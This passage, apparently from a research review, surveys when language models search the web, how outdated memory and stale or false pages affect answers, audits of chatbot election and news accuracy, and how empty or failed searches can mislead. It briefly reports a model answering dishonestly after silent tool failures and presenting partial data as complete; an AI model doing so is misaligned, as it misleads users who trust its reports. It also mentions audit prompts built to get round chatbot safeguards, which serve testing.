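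A question about the Riemann hypothesis does not look like one about current events, so a model that followed the narrower wording would probably give no warning. The broader wording covers this question, but it also covers almost every other question, so a model that applied it literally would add the warning to most of its answers.

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) includes an earlier prompt, for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, that comes closer to a rule for searching. It instructs the model to call a tool that could supply missing information before asking the user for it, and to search again when the results aren't what it was looking for. However, a model that recalls "nobody has proved it" has no sign that information is missing.

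OpenAI advises developers to use search for current events, which is too general to settle which questions need a search. Amani and colleagues tested the effect of more specific instructions on three OpenAI models, using system prompts that other people had reverse-engineered and posted online. They copied the search instructions from one model's system prompt to another's and reran the same 1,000 test prompts. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. The posted system prompts may not match the real ones exactly, but the experiment suggests that how often a model searches depends more on the model than on its instructions.

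### Measured uncertainty

Software can also trigger a search when the model seems unsure. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), the model drafts an answer from memory, and the system calculates the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. A higher average means the model gave those tokens lower probabilities. On two standard question sets, answers with higher averages were less often correct, so a system can retrieve documents only when the average exceeds a set threshold.

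*PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between two answers to decide when to search. The model answers once directly and once after writing itself a short background passage. If the two answers match, the system accepts them, and otherwise it retrieves documents. Over six question sets, the system retrieved for 75.5% of questions and scored 35.0% on exact matches with the reference answer, compared with 33.7% for a standard system that always retrieved. The improvement came from a better way of choosing documents, and using that method on every question raised the score slightly further, to 35.6%. Skipping a quarter of the retrievals therefore lowered the score by about half a point, which may be a worthwhile trade-off.

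A model that reasons at length may need a fact halfway through that nobody could have anticipated from the question. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, built a system called REALM-Retrieve for this situation. It works as follows:

1. The model starts reasoning. A small classifier marks where each step of the argument ends, on average every 127 tokens.
2. At the end of a step, the system calculates an uncertainty score from three signals. It asks the model how confident it is in its conclusion so far. It checks how well the document collection covers the people and things named in the step. At important steps, it also samples three alternative continuations and measures how far they disagree. The weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.
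3. A small network takes the score, the question, the reasoning so far and the earlier retrievals, and outputs a number. If this is above 0.65, the system pauses the model and writes a query.
4. The system finds up to five passages, keeps only the relevant sentences and adds them to the model's input. The model then continues reasoning.

Guo and colleagues trained the network in step 3 with a reward equal to the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for each retrieval and for the time it took. This reward turns the search criterion into a training target, except that it assigns every question the same stakes.

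One of the paper's example questions is who directed the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalled the year, 1989, with low uncertainty, and the system retrieved nothing. It did retrieve when the model checked the film's name, and again for the director. A system that retrieved after every sentence did so four times for the same question, including for some well-known facts.

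The next table gives results for a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer, and a score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Retrievals per question | F1 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 48.7 | 12.4 |
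| One retrieval at the start | 1.0 | 59.4 | 13.2 |
| Retrieval at fixed intervals (IRCoT) | 3.4 | 65.4 | 18.7 |
| Trained search policy (Search-R1) | 2.4 | 66.8 | 15.8 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 1.8 | 71.2 | 14.1 |

The timing of retrievals matters a good deal. When Guo and colleagues replaced the uncertainty score with a random one, the system retrieved just as often, but its F1 fell to 62.7.

No published test covers the hard case for any of these three methods. The existing tests use questions about settled facts, where a model is mostly uncertain because the fact is obscure. Token probabilities, agreement between answers and stated confidence all measure how firmly a model has learned something, and a model with a June 2026 cutoff has learned very firmly that the Riemann hypothesis is open. REALM-Retrieve's document check would probably not help either, because it measures how well the documents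 cover a subject and ignores their dates.

### Trained policies

The third way is to train the model itself to search at the right moments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), researchers use this to teach models whether, when and how to search, often by rewarding them for answering correctly while using few resources on retrieval.

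A training reward that penalises every search equally also discourages necessary searches. *SAAS* (2026) avoids this by first estimating, for each training question, whether the model in its current state needs to search. It penalises every search if the model doesn't need to, and otherwise penalises only the searches beyond the shortest successful sequence.

Models can also learn to signal doubt as they reason. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to write a special marker when its reasoning was likely to go wrong, which other software could use as a cue to retrieve information. After training, the marker appeared in 59% of the responses with wrong answers, up from 38%, but the other 41% still had no warning.

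Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal numbers of six open models to predict whether each model needed a tool for a given question. The classifiers were generally more accurate than the models' own answers about whether they needed one, and they improved results when the number of tool calls was limited. Classifiers that predicted whether a call would actually help were not reliable.

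All of these methods train models on questions with fixed reference answers, which is a problem when the facts later change. Suppose a developer had trained a model in spring 2026 on the question "Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis?" The reference answer would have been no, and the model could have given it without searching. A reward like that of SAAS would then have treated a search as wasteful and made the model less likely to search, which was correct in spring but harmful by December. A developer could try to prevent this by training on questions whose answers changed after the model's cutoff, so that the model is rewarded for searching even when a question is familiar.

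### An audit of five commercial models

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested how commercial models choose whether to search. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with the help of AI models. Half were about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as the researchers knew. One was which precious metal's price in New Delhi fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams on 18 November. The other half were about common knowledge, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question included the option "Not enough information to answer".

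They gave each model its own company's search tool and calculated two scores, both between −1 and 1. The Net Awareness Score (NAS) is for the news questions:

NAS = (aware responses − unaware responses) / number of news questions

A response counts as aware if the model searched and answered correctly. It counts as unaware if the model did not search and then answered wrongly, abstained, or chose the right option but gave a reason that did not match the reference explanation. All other responses score zero. GPT-5 mini, for example, gave aware responses to 77% of the news questions and unaware ones to about 5%, for a NAS of 0.72.

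The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) does the same for the common-knowledge questions. It adds a point for a correct, properly explained answer given without a search and subtracts one for a search or an abstention.

| Model | Searched on news questions | With a temporal cue | Without one | Searched on common knowledge | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 98% | 82% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
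| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 99% | 77% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64% | 62% | 66% | 11% | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20% | 34% | 2% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is missing because the researchers' software recorded a search on every question, whether or not the model had searched. Their check for searches by Claude 3.5 Haiku is unverified, and a limit on that model's output length may have cut off some answers.

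GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on nearly all the news questions and almost none of the others. Mistral Small rarely searched, although 38 of its 39 searches led to a correct answer. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 news questions where it did not search. It may have detected that it lacked the fact and still not searched, or it may just abstain readily.

This success depended partly on how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a temporal cue such as "2025", "November" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 common-knowledge questions. Without a cue, the NAS on news questions fell from 0.83 to 0.58 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.85 to 0.57 for Grok 4 Fast, and from −0.28 to −0.81 for Mistral Small.

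In one respect, the Riemann question is harder than even the questions without a cue, because a model already has a familiar answer that it can give without searching. The questions without a cue ask about details that were not in the models' training data, such as the price of gold on a certain day. The search rates of 77% and 82% are therefore probably higher than the same models would achieve on well-known facts that have changed.

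The audit is small, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every question once in each condition. Nobody checked the questions by hand. Some refer to "the article" without naming it, and at least one has a wrong date in its answer key. Without search, the models were right on 69–79% of the news questions they chose to answer, so some of those questions could be answered by informed guessing. KIS also depends heavily on an AI judge that compared the models' explanations with the reference ones. Without the judge, KIS rises to 0.97–0.99 for every model in the table except Claude.

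Most of the models had a system prompt instructing them to search only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know. GPT-5 mini never received it because of a software error, so its search rate of 92% is not strictly comparable with Mistral Small's 20%. Grok 4 Fast did receive the instruction and still searched on 90% of the news questions, so the instruction alone does not explain why Mistral Small searched so little. Taken literally, the instruction would discourage a search on the Riemann question, which asks for neither current information nor an obscure fact.

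### When searching makes answers worse

Searching too little is the more obvious danger when knowledge is outdated, but models also search when it can't help. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these concern things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out information needed to answer ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The right response to all of these is to abstain, which in this study includes pointing out the problem or asking for clarification.

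Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search, mostly over a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these changes relative to the starting figures, as a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%. In percentage points they are about 13 and 7.

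The effect of search on abstention also varied widely between models. Hermes 3 3B, one of the two smallest, abstained correctly on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi K2's rate rose slightly. Search made most of the models worse at abstaining, but usually by a few points, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by about 13 points.

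The cost rose for all of them. Xie and colleagues measured it in tokens per correct response:

TPC = total cost / number of correct responses

A question's weighted token total is the number of tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the number it reads, plus 500 for each search. Search doubled the average TPC, from 382 to 765. When the researchers raised the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19, most of the improvement on answerable questions came with the first search. Accuracy levelled off at about seven searches, but correct abstentions kept falling and the token total kept rising.

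One reason is that documents mostly record what people know. A page about tigers might give the number of cubs they have, but it usually won't mention that they don't lay eggs. Only 13–22% of the documents that the models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. The models abstained correctly less than 20% of the time when every retrieved document seemed to support an answer, compared with about 90% of the time or more when every document pointed to a problem with the question.

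Telling six of the models in the prompt that they could abstain raised correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2%, and giving them examples raised the figure to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in each case, and the average cost went down.

This study tests obscure and flawed questions more than questions whose answers have changed. Replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 reduced accuracy on answerable questions only from 71.4% to 71.1%. If many of the answers had changed in those seven years, the older copy should have done much worse. The 13-point gain therefore measures what search adds to a model's knowledge of settled facts, and the gain on facts that have changed could be quite different.

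Whether a search is excessive also depends on the date. This study counts unsolved problems among the questions nobody can answer, and treats searching on them as wasted effort. "Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?" was such a question until 20 November 2026, and abstaining without a search was the right response. It now has an answer, but a model with a June cutoff can find it only by searching. In one remedy that Xie and colleagues tested, the model assesses whether a question is answerable before it responds. This raised correct abstentions to 61.5%, but a model that made the assessment from memory in December would still classify the Riemann question as unanswerable and might never run the search that could correct that mistake.

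## How far search corrects an outdated memory

A model that searches still has to find a page with the current answer and then use that answer. Search clearly helps, but few published figures isolate how much, and the gain depends on what the model already knew.

### Scores with and without search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a useful baseline because it tests models both with and without browsing. OpenAI asked its models for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. An older model, o3, then split each answer into separate claims and checked them on the web. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 in both settings. However, this ratio compares the two models and doesn't show how much browsing helped either of them. Many of the prompts also asked for biographies of notable people, most of which change slowly.

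The same report shows how unreliable memory can be for obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning version of GPT-5 without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined the other 5%. A smaller version answered only 22% correctly, but it also gave fewer wrong answers (26%) because it declined about half the questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives newer figures on factual accuracy but doesn't separate answers that used browsing from answers given from memory. OpenAI tested the model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses included an error only 3% less often, because each response contained more claims.

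*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. All 11 models scored below 2% without search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it, so nearly all their correct answers depended on search. The gain of at least 26 percentage points is about twice what Xie and colleagues found on mostly settled facts, where models could already answer over half the questions from memory.

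Even the best model failed on more than half of the questions, but the questions are unusually hard. Three people tried each one, and the makers discarded it if any of the three solved it within 30 minutes. Models should do much better on ordinary questions, such as who runs a company.

Even when a search returns a page, the answer can be wrong because the page is outdated or false, or because the model answers from memory instead.

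### Pages that are out of date

Pages go out of date just as a model's memory does, so the half-life formula applies to both. Suppose a model with a June cutoff searches in early December for a company's latest model and finds a page from early September. The page's facts are three months old, and the model's are just over five. With a half-life of three months, the chance that the answer still holds is 0.30 from memory and 0.50 from the page, so the page is more reliable but still as likely to be wrong as right.

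A page about a fact with that half-life must be no more than two weeks old to have a 90% chance of being current. If the half-life is ten years, the page can be 18 months old. A search tool that treats anything from the past year as recent is therefore too lax for the first kind of fact and stricter than necessary for the second.

The date on a page can also mislead. A page has a publication date, often a later edit date, and a date its facts apply to. For example, a county election office might correct a phone number in October 2026 on a page that still lists the 2024 deadlines. Anthropic's search tool gives the model the date a site was last updated, which here would be October 2026, so the page would look new.

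Elections are a good example. In the US, registration deadlines and postal ballot procedures differ by state and county and change with every election cycle, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. A voter who gets the wrong year's deadline from an AI system can miss the real one, even if the answer accurately repeats an official page.

### Whether models follow the page or their memory

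A fact that appeared thousands of times in training can outweigh one sentence on a retrieved page. *LiveBrowseComp* cites work by Du and colleagues showing that models tend to rely on prior knowledge even when they are given the evidence.

Before introducing a new test, LiveBrowseComp uses several existing ones to investigate whether models search for answers or only check what they already believe. One of these is BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

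Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro managed 20.4%. With search, the two had similar scores of 73.0% and 69.8%, but DeepSeek found far more of its answers by searching. A high score on an older search test is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at searching.

Next they traced where each search query came from. For every model, more than half of the queries were built on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. The share rose above 60% later in the search. Starting from a guess isn't necessarily a mistake, since good researchers often do the same. But when a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used it in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25–32% of the time. Some of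 those documents may have repeated what a model had already established, so the models probably neglected useful pages less often than these figures suggest.

Finally, they let the models search a collection from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only looked relevant. The average score of six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. A model that relied on its memory would have scored about as well as it did without search.

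The makers call the whole pattern "intrinsic knowledge dependence". They think models use search mainly to confirm guesses, and that the process fails when search can't confirm them. That fits where the queries come from, but the last experiment shows that these models often abandon what they remember when no page supports it, which would be an improvement if the remembered fact were outdated. The scoring also gives no credit for abstaining, so a model that honestly reported finding nothing would be marked wrong.

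Together, the experiments suggest that memory affects what these models search for more than what they answer. This could still preserve an outdated belief. A model that recalls the Riemann hypothesis as open might search for "main obstacles to proving the Riemann hypothesis", and most pages matching those words would predate the proof.

Models get no help from memory on the new test. It uses recent events from six databases, covering subjects such as films, football matches, earthquakes and software flaws, and leaves out famous events that a model might have picked up late in training. In one question, a chain of clues, including a pun on the initials of the World Health Organization, leads to WorkTime, a piece of software with a security flaw. This table compares some models' average scores, with search, on the old and new tests.

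| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |

The 11 models' scores dropped by about 29 points on average. DeepSeek v3.2 lost the least and rose from last place to sixth. The drop more likely came from the loss of memory than from the smaller number of pages that usually exist about newer facts, because people who tried both tests solved 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones.

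However, the test doesn't cover cases where a model has a firm, outdated belief. The models had no answer in memory for these questions, unlike for the Riemann question. Testing how search affects outdated beliefs would require well-known facts that changed after the cutoff, which LiveBrowseComp excludes by design.

Models can make good use of a page that addresses the question directly. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already examined. Researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well they identified each possible verdict. The best setup scored 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of the most relevant PolitiFact articles, against 0.27 without them. The researchers concluded that the main limitation is access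 to the right information, not reasoning. The experiment was close to an ideal case, since a summary of a fact-check usually contains the verdict, and a web search rarely returns anything so well matched to the question.

### Pages that are false

A model can't easily use its memory to reject false claims about recent events, because they happened after its training. It has to judge the pages it finds by their sources and by whether they agree with each other.

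The newest test of this is fairly reassuring. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions. Each was based on a false story that China, Iran or Russia had promoted and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

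Thirty questions is a small sample. NewsGuard had also already investigated all of the stories, so results may be worse for a claim that nobody has checked yet. Even a published correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims, both before and after it published its own articles on them. In the later cases, the models either didn't find Full Fact's article or didn't use it.

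The choice of sources is another weakness. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which the company Forum AI put over 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT and China's *Global Times*, in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to News Times (2026). The figure for ChatGPT was 51%. Citing these outlets isn't always a mistake, since RT is a reasonable source for what the Russian government claims, though a much weaker one for facts such as who shelled a monastery.

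### When memory and a page disagree

Suppose that a model recalls one answer and a page gives another, and that one of the two is right. How much the page should count depends on p, the chance that the recalled answer is right today, and on how informative the page is. Let L be the number of times more likely such a page is to give its answer if that answer is right than if the recalled one is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the page is right are

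[(1 − p) / p] × L

An ordinary, fairly careful web page might have an L of about 10. A page that would give the same answer whether or not that answer was true has an L of 1, so it should not change the model's answer.

The next table uses the values of p from the earlier search calculation. The pages are examples, and the values of L are rough guesses.

| Question | Recalled answer | p | What the page gives | L | Chance that the page is right |
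|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did Riemann first state his hypothesis? | 1859 | 0.99 | 1869, on an ordinary web page | 10 | 9% |
| Which public AI model is the strongest? | Claude Fable 5 | 0.24 | Claude Fable 5.2, on an ordinary page from last week | 10 | 97% |
| Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis? | No | 0.987 | Yes, in an announcement by an unknown author | 10 | 12% |
| The same question | No | 0.987 | Yes, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' certificate | 10,000 | 99% |

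An ordinary page is enough to replace a fast-changing fact but not a date that thousands of sources agree on. This gives a rule that a model can follow without calculating anything:

1. Date each answer by the time its facts describe, not by when someone published or edited the page. For a recalled answer, this is the knowledge cutoff at the latest.
2. If the answer changes often, use the reliable source whose facts are the most recent.
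3. If the answer rarely or never changes, keep the recalled answer unless the page is strong enough to overturn it.
4. If a page contradicts memory on something important but is too weak to settle the matter, search again for independent confirmation.

Confirmation has to be independent. If two pages have separate evidence and each has an L of 10, their combined L is 100, but ten websites that copied the same press release provide little more evidence than one. This matters most for propaganda, where one organisation may run many of the sites that repeat a story.

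The rule depends on the model knowing whether a fact is stable or changing. If it gets p wrong and treats a changing fact as stable, it may not search at all, and if it does search, it will reject good pages because they disagree with its memory.

### The rule and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 December 2026, a search for whether anyone has proved the Riemann hypothesis might return Anthropic's August post, according to which nobody had, and the certificate of 21 November. Both are reliable, and they don't contradict each other, because the post was correct in August. The certificate covers a later date, so the model should answer yes.

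Suppose the search also returns an encyclopaedia article, last edited on 1 December, that still lists the hypothesis as unsolved. If the model favoured the page with the latest date, it would rely on this article and answer wrongly. The December edit may only have fixed a typo in a text that is years old. One clue that the text is outdated is that it doesn't mention the November proof, even to dispute it.

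The example also shows that the rule is incomplete. Even if someone wrote the whole article on 1 December, it shouldn't outweigh the certificate, because a correct proof can't stop being correct. Some facts can change in only one direction, such as whether a person has died or whether a theorem has a proof. For these, a reliable report of the change should outweigh any later page that just repeats the old answer. Only a page that addresses the report, for example by identifying an error in the proof, should reopen the question.

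If the search returned only the August post, the model could conclude that there was no proof up to August. That is two months more recent than its own memory, but it leaves more than three months uncovered.

An announcement by an unknown author is harder to deal with. People have announced many false proofs of the hypothesis, so an L of 10 is generous. If the announcement has a 12% chance of being right, the model shouldn't answer yes, but it shouldn't dismiss the page either. One more search, for the author's name or for a check of the proof, would probably settle it. In late November 2026, that search would have led to the certificate.

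### Audits of assistants in use

Outside organisations test the assistants that people use, which combine memory and search. Their results include errors from every source, but the testers usually can't tell whether a mistake came from the model's memory or from a page it found.

The largest of these audits concerns the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and its founder described the interim results on 26 October (Gardner, 2026, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). By then the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took the questions from Google's most common search suggestions and asked about voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races. The answers averaged about ten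 citations each, so most must have drawn on search.

In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all questions, 5.1% of the answers contained a clear factual error.

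These results are interim, and the nonprofit planned to publish its full methodology only with a final report in early November. The results also don't explain why the services differed so much when all of them could use the same public web.

The services refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of the voting questions asked in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions asked in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

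Other audits of election answers report much higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of the voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of the election answers it tested, and in about 52% of Grok's. It judged that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. These studies used different questions and counted different faults, so their figures can't be averaged into one error rate. An incomplete answer may contain nothing false, and people can disagree about whether an answer is biased.

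The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the best-known audit of news answers in October 2025. According to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, public broadcasters in 18 countries gave chatbots access to their articles, asked about specific stories in 14 languages, and found faults in about 45% of the answers. The chatbots could read the relevant articles, so outdated memory alone can't explain the result. However, the audit is over a year old, and current models are newer.

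A chatbot that answers a question well one day may not do so the next, and audits that ask each question once can miss this. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or a number. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. One model abandoned a previously coherent answer.

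### Fewer refusals and more falsehoods

An assistant can avoid some errors by declining to answer. NewsGuard has regularly tested leading chatbots on false claims in the news since 2024, and its audits suggest that they have become less willing to decline. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated the false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. They declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024, as beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* notes, but none in August 2025. The remaining answers must have debunked the claims.

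| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard names the drop in refusals as a key factor in the rise, but it probably isn't the only one. Of the prompts they answered, the chatbots got 26% wrong in 2024 (18 out of 69) and 35% wrong in 2025. If they had answered every prompt in 2025 as accurately as in 2024, they would have repeated 26% of the claims, which accounts for about half of the increase. The other half could have happened because the chatbots became less accurate, or because the prompts they used to decline were harder than the rest.

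More access to the web may have contributed, since it exposes a model to false pages as well as true ones. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity, a service built around search, gave no false answers in 2024, but nearly half its answers were false in August 2025. NewsGuard doesn't explain the decline, according to Euronews.

These percentages come from prompts about false claims, so they aren't error rates for ordinary questions. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard tests each chatbot on ten false claims, each presented in three ways: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts, and the lowest rate in August 2025, Claude's 10%, represents three answers.

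Each edition tests only ten claims, so the results also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the rate of repeated false claims at 20%, one month before the 35% result. The combined rate of false answers and refusals was 40% in June and 25% in July. Comparing two single months is therefore weak evidence that the rate doubled. The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* covers 11 chatbots, which repeated the false claims just over 28% of the time.

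In 2025 the chatbots debunked 14 more false claims in every hundred than in 2024, but they also repeated 17 more. If a refusal neither helps nor harms, users were better off only if a false answer does less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be true for celebrity gossip, but it is hard to defend for a voting deadline.

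## What an empty search result can mean

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a footbridge has reopened after repairs, and the search finds no answer. The bridge may still be closed, but there are other explanations. The assistant may have searched for "Mill Lane footbridge" when the council calls it "River Path crossing 14". The search service may have been overloaded. The council's announcement may be an hour old and not yet in the engine's index, the stored collection of pages it searches. Or the engine may have returned ten pages about other bridges, so the result doesn't look empty even though none of the pages answers the question.

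| Cause | What the model receives | What could reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing exists to be found | An empty list, or unrelated pages | Sources that would have covered the subject don't mention it |
| The query was badly put | An empty list, or unrelated pages | A query with different terms finds something |
| The tool failed | An error, or sometimes an empty list | An error code, or a test query that should always work and doesn't |
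| The index lacks the source or is out of date | An empty list, or old pages | Opening the source directly |
| The engine returned irrelevant pages | A full list of results | Reading the pages, none of which answers the question |

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "data void" for a subject on which little or no content exists. The bridge could be such a subject, and may have reopened without anyone mentioning it online.

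Poorly worded queries are common, but strong models usually recover from them. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and models on document collections that contained the answer. People found the right document with their first query about 80% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, about 70%. When the first query failed, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still found the document in over 90% of cases. One failed query is therefore weak evidence that a document doesn't exist.

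A search index is more likely to lack a page if the website is new. Guerra and colleagues rank old sites that search engines index automatically as the most visible, followed by new sites that someone has had indexed manually, and last, new sites that search engines have to discover by themselves.

Even when a service has a page's address, the model may not get the page's current text. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on their own websites and asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about them between September and November 2026. After the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's service began giving updated answers in about 30 minutes, but the other two gave outdated answers for a day or more. None of the three could read text that a page adds with JavaScript, code that runs in a reader's browser. xAI's service also ignored everything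 after the first half megabyte of a page. The council's announcement could therefore be visible to a person but missing from the text the model receives.

The last cause is the hardest to notice, because a typical search tool returns its best matches even when they are poor. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and removed the articles that answered each test question. The tool still returned a full set of passages, and 65% of the models' wrong answers copied something from an irrelevant one.

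Software can't yet catch such misses reliably. The researchers built a detector that used the engine's ranking scores and limited it to rejecting at most about 5% of good searches. In tests with one model, it caught misses on 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A stricter detector, using a language model as a judge, raised those figures to 61% and 71%, but it rejected searches on around 30% of the answerable questions.

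A search can also fail after the engine has found the right page. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) traced cases in which a search system retrieved a page containing the right passage but never gave the model that passage.

### Signalled and silent failure

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure as any tool response that lacks valid, usable data for answering the question. A failure is signalled if the response includes an error, and silent if the response looks successful. An empty result is therefore a silent failure even if the tool worked perfectly and there was nothing to find, because the model still has no data to answer from.

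In Sethi and colleagues' main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly in up to 45% of cases after silent failures, but never after signalled ones.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation lists six error codes. The next steps in this table are suggestions.

| Error code | Meaning | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| `too_many_requests` | The account has exceeded its rate limit | Wait, then repeat the query |
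| `invalid_tool_input` | The query is not valid | Correct it |
| `query_too_long` | The query exceeds the maximum length | Shorten it |
| `request_too_large` | The request is too large, usually because it lists too many websites to include or exclude | Shorten the list |
| `max_uses_exceeded` | The model has used up its searches for this turn | Stop searching |
| `unavailable` | The search service had an internal error | Try again later |

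None of these codes is evidence about the bridge. They show only that the search didn't take place.

Anthropic sends these errors inside a response with the status code 200, which normally means success on the web, so software that checks only the status code would miss them. A search that runs properly but matches nothing returns an empty list with no error code. A search for news that a bridge has reopened could come back empty because the bridge is still closed, the query was badly worded or the index has a gap.

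A silent failure can also return real data. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of a database that returns only the first 1,000 of its 10,000 records, which the model then presents as all of them. The researchers confirmed 91 silent failures by hand in 15 biology tools. Of these, 52 arose in the tools' APIs, the interfaces through which other programs request data. The researchers picked tools with suspected problems, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are.

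One remedy is to have software label the result of every lookup before the model sees it. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes four labels: resolved, empty match, lookup error and stale. The software should never convert an empty match or an error into "zero" or "no". If a hospital database times out, for example, the model should not conclude that the hospital has no free beds. Song would count an empty match as a real negative only where the source's coverage justifies it. Song has not tested this design in a controlled experiment.

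### SilentProbe: "vp" and "vice_president"

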